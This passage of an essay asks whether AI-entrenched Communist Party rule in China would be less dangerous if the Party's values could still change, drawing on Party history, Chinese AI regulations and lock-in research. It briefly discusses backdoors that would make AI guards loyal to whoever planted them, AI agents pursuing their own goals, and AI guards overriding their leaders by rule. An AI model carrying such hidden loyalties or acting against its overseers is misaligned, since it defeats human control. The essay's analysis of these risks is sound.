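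An AI that had to enforce the 1969 party constitution would have had grounds in September 1971 both to protect Lin Biao and to arrest him. Nothing in the constitution allowed Mao to dismiss his successor on his own, so the AI might have treated Mao's tour as an intrigue against the lawful heir. But the constitution also required vigilance against "careerists, conspirators and double-dealers" who might usurp the leadership. Which rule applied depended on whether there was a plot, and the people best placed to tell the AI were Mao's staff and Lin's.

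For almost two years after Lin's death, the constitution in force still named him as the next leader of China, although the Party called him a traitor. It had no article on amendments, but it made the congress the Party's highest body, so the AI would probably have accepted the new text that the Tenth Congress adopted in August 1973. Wang Hongwen, a young radical whom Mao had promoted, presented that text. In *On the Revision of the Party Constitution*, Wang (1973) told the delegates that Party organisations had submitted forty-one drafts and that the final version followed Mao's "specific proposals". The drafters had "completely deleted" the paragraph about Lin. Wang insisted that the Ninth Congress of 1969, which had adopted that paragraph, had been right about everything else.

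The 1973 constitution named no successor and added that revolutions like the Cultural Revolution would have to happen "many times in the future". An AI that accepted the congress's authority over the text would have dropped Lin as successor and prepared for more such revolutions. China Daily's *The 9th National Congress* (2010) called the guidelines of the 1969 congress "utterly wrong".

An AI that enforced either constitution would have mattered most in October 1976, when a few of the Party's top leaders had guards arrest others, including Wang, at a meeting. Both constitutions had the Central Committee choose the top leaders, and neither allowed such arrests. Later accounts suggest that the plotters considered calling a vote instead but were not sure they would win it. AI guards loyal to the rules would have stopped the arrests that began the Party's one great change of values since 1949.

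### Asking the original interpreter

MacAskill's essay also describes an AI that enforces a constitution. He supposes that one power dominates the world and wants its constitution to last indefinitely, so it builds an AGI that understands the constitution and whose goal is to enforce it. The power lets the AGI run the country, or has every military and police system obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. It stores copies of the AGI in several places in case of accidents. Like the institution in *AGI and Lock-in*, it also reloads the original AGI to check that the working systems still follow the constitution as first understood. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the American constitution means, rather than having the Supreme Court interpret it.

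This need not make values permanent. If the constitution lets a congress amend anything in it, the AI would preserve that power, and the country's goals could change when the delegates changed their minds. With Stalin's copies, by contrast, there would be nobody else to amend anything.

Reloading the original also protects against only one kind of error. A copy restored to its state of April 1969 would believe Lin Biao was the most loyal man in China, and it would have to judge his guilt from whatever files its keepers showed it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest briefing several restored copies in different ways and having them debate the question. That should help against accidental bias, but it would help much less in a state where one office controlled all the files.

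China has long experience with fixed texts that had no such interpreter. In 136 BC the Han dynasty established official teachers for the five Confucian classics, and candidates for government office studied Confucian texts until the court abolished the civil service examinations in 1905. Over those two thousand years, the accepted meaning of the texts changed far more than their wording. In the 1190s the court banned the teachings of the philosopher Zhu Xi as "false learning", but in 1313 a later dynasty made his commentaries the standard reading for the examinations. In 1897 the reformer Kang Youwei argued that Confucius himself had been a reformer, and used this reading to support a constitutional monarchy.

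Rulers who disliked the classics found them hard to get rid of. In 1394 the founder of the Ming dynasty had scholars cut some 85 passages from the *Mencius*, a book in which the people matter more than the ruler. His son's court restored the passages. So the classics limited emperors a little, and scholars who wanted change could usually find support for it in them.

They could do this because Confucius was dead and his sayings were short. Kang could claim to have recovered the true meaning, and his opponents could only offer another reading. An AI with the authority to say what the original authors meant would end most such arguments, even if it was wrong. A system built in 1313 would have preserved Zhu Xi's understanding of Confucius, and one built by the Party today would preserve its present theorists' communism rather than Marx's.

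An AI without independent authority would have the opposite effect. If it served the current leader, it could within minutes write a scholarly argument that Xi Jinping Thought had always implied whatever he had just decided.

### What Chinese rules ask of AI now

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require anyone who provides or uses such services to adhere to the "core socialist values". The Party promoted twelve of these values at its 2012 congress, including prosperity, democracy, freedom, equality and patriotism. An AI that took the list as its aim would have much discretion, because the Party has never said how much freedom to give up for how much prosperity.

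The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, leaves much less to interpretation. Its section on violating the core socialist values lists eight kinds of forbidden content, beginning with inciting people to subvert state power and including harming the national image, separatism and obscenity. None of the twelve values appears in the list. The last item covers anything else that laws and regulations prohibit, so the government can forbid more content without revising the standard.

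Companies must test their models against at least 2,000 questions covering these and other risks, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. They may not train on a source if more than 5 percent of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". Companies also need at least 500 questions that the model must answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and heroes, so a model can't pass by refusing every awkward question. DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud business and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard. The American translators doubt that the government can enforce the standard's stricter parts.

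The standard also shows how a company would revise a model when the Party's line changed. Suppose a plenum expelled a general whom the official press had praised the month before. The company would add his name to a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it must update at least once a week, and a filter would catch most mentions of him. Within a month the company would have new test questions. If the model still praised him, engineers would fine-tune it by training it a little further on corrected answers, and they would repeat the safety assessment after any important update. Models installed on phones would receive the new keywords the next time they went online, whereas after Lin Biao's fall people had to cross his name out of their books by hand.

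These rules come closest to requiring loyalty to the current Party centre. The standard requires staff who do the monitoring to keep up with national policy, and nobody has to check this week's keywords against last week's or against the Party constitution. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 support this reading, because they place cybersecurity work under the Party's leadership.

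Some official projects look more like attempts to build an AI that obeys a doctrine. In 2024 a research institute under the internet regulator announced a chatbot trained partly on Xi Jinping Thought. *中共11亿元打造习思想AI 巨资建AI思想警察* (古, 2026) reports that the state news agency's website has since spent more than 1.1 billion yuan on Xinhua Yudian, an AI agent for studying and spreading Xi's doctrine. The article appeared on a website hostile to the Party and may not be reliable about the sum. But the owners of a tool that explains the leader's ideas have to update it after every major speech, and it would preserve the doctrine of 2026 only if they stopped.

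The state is also trying to influence what models learn in training. 人民网's *主流价值语料生态联盟召开工作会* (2026), from the *People's Daily* website, reports on an alliance that assembles "mainstream values" text for AI training and calls such text the "fuel" of large models. David Cowhig, who translates Chinese official documents, describes a separate official collection in *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure* (Cowhig, 2026). He thinks it helps models answer better in Chinese as well as filtering out suspect material. The collection's fourth version contains 120 gigabytes, according to IT之家's *中文互联网基础语料 4.0 发布* (2026). If that is all plain text, it comes to about 40 billion Chinese characters. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The collection would be less than 0.3 percent of such a total, so it could hardly determine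 a model's values by itself.

Party officials who write about AI and the internet mostly worry about what the public will read. *Beijing Looks to Hard-Wire Party Values into AI Systems* (Grey, 2025) quotes Zhao Weidong, a deputy head of propaganda in Beijing, calling on authorities to "strengthen value guidance over algorithms". Cowhig reports that the Ministry of State Security fears cheap, persuasive AI-written text could threaten the Party's hold on power. In an article that Cowhig also translated, Zhuang Rongwen, a deputy head of the central propaganda department, says officials removed 828 million items from the internet between 2021 and 2025.

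The 2023 measures do not cover most of the AI systems that could make Party rule permanent. They apply only to AI offered to the Chinese public, which leaves out systems that the army or the police build for their own use. If military AI followed the army's existing rules, it would be built to obey whoever chairs the Central Military Commission, because the Party constitution gives the chairman overall responsibility for the commission's work. Xi also holds that post.

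As of 2026, developers cannot reliably set a model's aims, whatever they want it to be loyal to. The Chinese standard compensates with filters and human monitors, which may be good enough for a chatbot that sometimes says the wrong thing, but a keyword list would do little to stop an armed system with the wrong aims. The standard also requires companies to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted and can trigger later. A backdoor in the guards' software could make the guards loyal to whoever planted it, and the general secretary might not find out until they refused an order from him.

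## Whether a Party that can still change is less dangerous

If the Party built its AI to obey whoever leads the Party at the time, the Party's values could keep changing. The last step of the objection from history is that this makes permanent Party rule less dangerous than people fear. That follows only if the changes tend to be improvements and come before someone decides to stop them.

### What the turn of 1978 was worth

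The Party's change of course in 1978 is the best evidence for the objection, because few changes of government anywhere have done as much good. When Mao died, China was poorer than much of sub-Saharan Africa. Over the next four decades, several hundred million people escaped extreme poverty, and officials stopped punishing millions of families for property a grandfather had owned.

The Party carried out the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution, which 80,000 Hours lists alongside the Holocaust among the worst crimes of the twentieth century, and it ended both without being overthrown. If some technology had made the Party impossible to remove in 1970, a forecaster who therefore expected an endless Cultural Revolution could have greatly overestimated the harm.

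The gains should be discounted somewhat. A government that has caused a famine can improve greatly just by not causing another. Ending bad policies does not fully explain the gains, since Russia also gave up central planning and its economy shrank for most of the 1990s. But South Korea and Taiwan also grew very fast, first under dictatorships and then with free elections, so such growth did not require one party to stay in power. The leaders who removed the class labels in 1979 also launched the one-child campaign the following year.

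### Changes for the worse

The same ability to change let the Party turn against its critics in 1957 and launch the Cultural Revolution in 1966, so a Chinese schoolteacher in 1956 had more to fear from the Party changing than from it staying the same. Almost any change helps when a ruler is about as cruel as rulers get, but change is riskier under a fairly mild one.

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that some stability protects good values. People might want basic human rights to last forever, and if a society leaves everything open to change, somebody could later lock in something terrible. Finnveden and his co-authors think it could be good to have institutions that can change only through a few processes people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The Party's values have been able to change when a leader dies or changes his mind, but not through a vote.

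One objection is that Mao's China was poor and badly informed, whereas AI would give future leaders security and good advice. Peter McCluskey makes a similar argument in *Beating China to ASI*, a LessWrong post about whether it matters which country first builds superintelligence. He thinks a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would gain little from policies that hurt people and, with superhuman advice on how to help them, would need only a little altruism for things to turn out well. He therefore worries mostly about psychopaths. He believes leaders differ much more within each country than between countries, and he considers Deng fairly non-psychopathic.

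A commenter reminded McCluskey that Deng had approved the crackdown of 1989. McCluskey replied that many politicians want to keep their party in power, and that Deng had allowed more freedom than his own interest required. The commenter disagreed, arguing that a party discredited by poverty and chaos needed results and had to allow some freedom to get them. Another commenter thought Mao was harder to explain by self-interest. Late in life, when nobody could challenge him, Mao encouraged workers and students to attack his own officials, apparently out of political conviction. If so, Mao's example weakens McCluskey's expectation more than Deng's record supports it, because Mao had both security and ideals when he started the Cultural Revolution.

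A ruler who lived for centuries would have more time to learn. In *Alignment to Evil*, another online discussion, one commenter hopes that a permanent dictator with somewhat more empathy than sadism would grow more generous over time, since kindness takes almost no effort when an obedient superintelligence does the work. Another replies that cruelty would take just as little effort, and that people easily combine warmth towards their own group with sadism towards outsiders. A third says a dictator's circle of concern might not only widen but also shrink, or swing back and forth. The Party's first thirty years fit the pessimists' view better. Officials who sincerely wanted to help poor peasants organised beatings of the peasants' neighbours, and the boundary between those to be helped and those to be attacked moved several times without disappearing.

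### Changes the Party could not make

The objection assumes, for the sake of argument, that the Party stays in power, and this fixes one of the Party's values. Whatever else its leaders come to want, they will keep preventing others from competing for their place, so none of the possible changes would let the people they govern dismiss them.

In *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, Goldstein and Salib (2026) explain why that omission matters. Elections let voters remove leaders without bloodshed when things are going badly, even if the voters don't know which policy is best. Goldstein and Salib expect this to become more valuable as the range of possible futures widens and as bad policies become easier to entrench, for example under a long-lived dictator. Chinese villagers knew by 1959 that the Great Leap Forward was failing, but they could not dismiss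 Mao, who was responsible for it and began the Cultural Revolution seven years later.

The limit also affects whom a mild Party would treat mildly. Goldstein and Salib draw on selectorate theory, which starts from the number of supporters a leader needs to stay in office. A leader who needs half the voters cannot afford to bribe them all, so he offers things everyone can use, such as roads and schools. A leader who needs only a few hundred generals and officials can tax everyone else and pay those few directly. China's leaders have nonetheless built many roads and schools, because they wanted growth and growth required them. But AI guards and officials would further reduce the number of supporters a leader needs, and a leader who needed almost none would provide public goods only as long as he wanted to.

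The objector has a good reply in Taiwan's history. The Kuomintang, which lost the civil war to the Communists, had organised itself on Leninist lines in the 1920s with Soviet help. It ruled Taiwan under martial law for 38 years, then legalised its opponents and lost the presidency in the 2000 election. So a party of this type can give up even its aim of staying in power. But if the Communist Party did the same, its rule would not be permanent. Taiwan's history is therefore a reason to doubt that the Party will rule for ever, but little evidence of how bad permanent rule would be. The Kuomintang also faced protesters at home and depended on American protection, and a Party with advanced AI might face neither kind of pressure.

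### People who cannot start a change

The Party executed Yu Luoke, who had written against inherited class labels, and nine years later it adopted much of his conclusion. A person labelled a landlord in 1950 had to wait 29 years for that change, and many did not live to see it. Even if a country benefits greatly from an improvement expected within a generation or two, the prospect does little for someone in a labour camp.

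Rulers have often made concessions because the people they harmed could threaten them. Goldstein and Salib describe a well-known model of this by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In the model, a rich elite faces a poor majority that might revolt. The elite can promise to share its wealth, but the poor know it will break its promise once the danger of revolt passes. Giving them the vote makes the promise believable, since a vote is hard to take back. If AI reduced the chance of revolt to zero, the elite would have no special reason to promise anything.

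Goldstein and Salib are not sure that it would. They point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hypothesis that new technology may put very destructive weapons within the reach of ordinary people, which would give leaders more to fear from citizens. They also suggest that AI agents might have their own goals and demand a share of the wealth. Neither possibility is very reassuring for the Party's subjects, because a government that feared home-made weapons would probably watch its people more closely, and AI agents with bargaining power would presumably use it for their own benefit.

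Some victims did start changes, as the objector can point out, but they had allies in power. The farmers of Xiaogang, who divided their land without permission, needed a protector in the provincial government. Many of the officials behind the turn of 1978 had spent years in disgrace, but they had friends at the top. Future victims may have no such allies. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that AI systems will deserve moral consideration and that an oppressive state will use them without granting them rights. Unlike the disgraced officials, these systems would have no former victims like themselves on the Standing Committee.

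### Prosperity without moral progress

If the Party turned mild and stayed that way, AI could help it avoid the worst errors of central planning, medicine would improve, and the average person might live rather well. Someone who judges a future by average welfare could be fairly happy with this one.

Such a future could still fall far short of what is possible. Over the past few centuries, many societies have extended their concern from nobles to peasants, from men to women and from their own people to foreigners, and some have begun to include animals. Much of this happened because people could publicly tell the powerful that they were wrong, and a secure dictator would never have to listen to such critics. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill says that futures under human control probably differ enormously in value, so a comfortable one may have only a small fraction of the value of the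 best.

He adds that any dictatorship gives up the gains from trade between people with different moral views. If one group cares most about protecting animals on Earth and another about settling distant stars, each can get nearly everything it wants by conceding what it cares less about. A single ruler has nobody to bargain with in this way. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *How to make the future better* worries instead that competition between many groups might derail philosophical progress more easily.

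Goldstein and Salib put less weight on moral progress. They argue that markets serve people even when everyone in them is selfish, so a future with fixed values could still go well. But they have in mind markets under a democratic government, which corrects market failures and redistributes some of the proceeds, so the Party's use of markets helps the objector less than it seems to. They also concede that fixed values would be more worrying if a good life consists of things like friendship and art rather than getting what one wants.

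### An American or a Chinese hegemon

MacAskill imagines either the United States or China dominating the world after someone builds superintelligence that does what its makers want. He says that country's system of government might change dramatically over time, but which country it was could still matter in the long run. He is answering people who believe that the effects of anything done today will eventually disappear. His example of a lasting effect is the American constitution of 1787, whose authors' values have survived for more than two centuries in a modified but recognisable form.

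On this view, the objector is right that a regime's survival matters less than the survival of its values, as MacAskill himself says. But later changes would not necessarily erase the starting point. Even if Xi's successors were free to revise everything he stood for, they would still have grown up in his Party, owe their careers to people he promoted, and start from his doctrine.

Critics on the same forums object that an American lead in AI could make one group's values just as permanent. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one commenter argues that whoever controlled superintelligence in a democracy would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else there and so destroy its checks and balances. Another fears that Americans, who tend to regard their values as universal, would be more inclined to impose them on the world. MacAskill partly agrees with the critics, and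 says in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that no single country should become hegemonic, because even a democracy could well turn autocratic once it no longer needed human workers and soldiers. Defenders of the United States answer that it has a stronger tradition of letting its values shift, and Goldstein and Salib argue that elections and separated powers exist to keep any one group from becoming dominant. The dispute matters to a choice between the two countries, but even if an American equivalent were just as bad, permanent Party rule would be no safer for its subjects.

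### A model with invented numbers

A small calculation can show how the chance of improvement depends on timing. All the numbers are invented, because the Party has made too few large changes for anyone to estimate real figures.

Suppose the Party is always either harsh or mild, and keeps power in both cases. In each generation of leaders, its values first freeze for good with probability *c*. If they do not freeze, a harsh Party turns mild with probability 0.3, and a mild Party turns harsh with probability 0.1. Let *h* be the chance that a Party which is harsh now ends up frozen in the mild state, and *m* the same chance for a Party which is mild now. Then:

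*h* = (1 − *c*) × (0.3*m* + 0.7*h*)

*m* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × (0.9*m* + 0.1*h*)

A harsh Party can end up mild only if it doesn't freeze in this generation. It then enters the next generation either mild or still harsh. A mild Party can also end up mild by freezing now, so the second equation has an extra *c*. Solving the two equations gives *h* = 0.3(1 − *c*) / (0.4 + 0.6*c*).

A harsh Party has about a 66 percent chance of ending up permanently mild if *c* is 0.05, but only a 21 percent chance if *c* is 0.5. The Party is equally able to change in both cases, but on average it gets nineteen opportunities before freezing when *c* is 0.05 and only one when *c* is 0.5. As *c* approaches zero, the chance approaches 75 percent, because a Party that went long enough without freezing would spend three-quarters of its time in the mild state.

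The Party's values eventually freeze, however small *c* is. *AGI and Lock-in* makes the same point about societies in general, which should eventually enter a stable state if they have some fixed chance of doing so each year. Openness therefore helps a harsh Party's subjects only if an improvement comes before the values freeze and lasts until they do.

The calculation also bears on MacAskill's point about starting positions. When *c* is 0.05, a Party that starts mild has a 78 percent chance of ending mild, 12 percentage points higher than one that starts harsh. When *c* is 0.5, its chance is 93 percent, 71 points higher. Early differences fade if the values stay open to change for long enough, but they matter a great deal if the values freeze soon. Early freezing would also protect people living under a mild Party from a turn to harsh rule like the one in 1957.

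Advanced AI could make freezing easier while also weakening the causes that once turned a harsh Party mild, such as a leader's death or dependence on skilled people. Lowering the 0.3 represents that loss:

| Chance per generation that a harsh Party turns mild | *c* near zero | *c* = 0.05 | *c* = 0.2 | *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75% | 66% | 46% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 40% | 22% | 8% |
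| 0.03 | 23% | 16% | 8% | 3% |

*Each entry is the chance that a Party which starts harsh ends up frozen in the mild state.*

Both effects together reduce the chance from 66 percent to 3 percent. AI might also make changes for the worse rarer. But if both probabilities fall to a tenth of their original values, so that a mild Party turns harsh with a chance of only 0.01, a harsh Party still has just a 32 percent chance when *c* is 0.05. The lower chance of improving outweighs the lower chance of relapse.

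The model gives harsh and mild leaders the same chance of freezing their values, which is probably too optimistic. Leaders who tolerate argument have less reason to forbid their successors from changing course. If harsh values freeze with probability 0.2 and mild ones with probability 0.05, and the chances of turning return to their original values, a harsh Party has only a 29 percent chance of ending up mild. That is lower than if both kinds froze at 0.2 or both at 0.05, because mild values now stay unfrozen long enough for someone to reverse them, while harsh values freeze quickly.

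To delay freezing, MacAskill proposes in the Forethought essay *How to Make the Future Better* that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them, perhaps after twenty years. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to lapse after nineteen years, and the countries that set up the satellite network Intelsat began with interim agreements, which helped persuade hesitant governments to join. The Party already reconsiders its constitution at a congress every five years. But an expiry date helps only if someone is free to refuse renewal, and the Party's leaders choose most of the delegates who vote.

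### Splitting the risk estimate

80,000 Hours breaks its estimate of "lock-in risk" into three steps, where others often give a single number. For roughly the next century, it gives a 25 percent chance that technology makes permanent entrenchment possible, a 25 percent chance that some leader or group then tries it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt succeeds. The product is about 0.3 percent. This figure covers any regime anywhere, but only if the regime leaves its people no hope that things will improve. It would exclude a Party that ruled for ever but turned mild in 2080, so it cannot be used to estimate how much a capacity to change would reduce the danger.

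An assessor should estimate the chance of permanent rule separately, with one estimate for China and another for the world. 80,000 Hours notes that a regime could entrench itself in one large country without inventing the technology, since it could buy, copy or steal it. According to David Althaus, who has written about the risks from malevolent leaders, 80,000 Hours estimates in the same profile that the chance of a totalitarian regime controlling the whole world indefinitely is only about 1 in 30,000. His own probability that such a regime will control a non-trivial part of humanity's future is considerably higher. The estimate for the world also depends heavily on how many independent countries remain. 80,000 Hours quotes Caplan's estimate of a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. Caplan lowers this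 to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 percent if only one country remains.

The next estimate is the chance that the Party's values become fixed, given that its rule is permanent. It needs a date, because over a long enough period almost any such chance approaches certainty. Then come two judgements of harm, one for a Party with fixed values and one for a Party still able to change. The first has to average over the values that might be fixed, mild ones included. The second has to include people who suffer while they wait, and the chance that the next change is for the worse. The pieces fit together like this:

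Expected harm = chance of permanent rule × (chance that values are fixed × harm if fixed + chance that they stay open × harm if open)

In another invented example, the chance of permanent rule is 20 percent, and the harm if values are fixed is 80 on a scale of 100. An assessor lowers the chance of fixed values from 50 to 20 percent because of the Party's history.

| Harm if values stay open | Expected harm before | Expected harm after | Reduction |
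|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 | 11.2 | 14% |
| 10 | 9 | 4.8 | 47% |

Someone who fears, as Amodei does, a government that its people can neither escape nor stop belongs near the first row. Someone who fears, as Aschenbrenner does, that errors will never be corrected might belong nearer the second, if he trusts the Party's leaders to correct them. The two could agree on every probability and still disagree about how reassuring the Party's history is.
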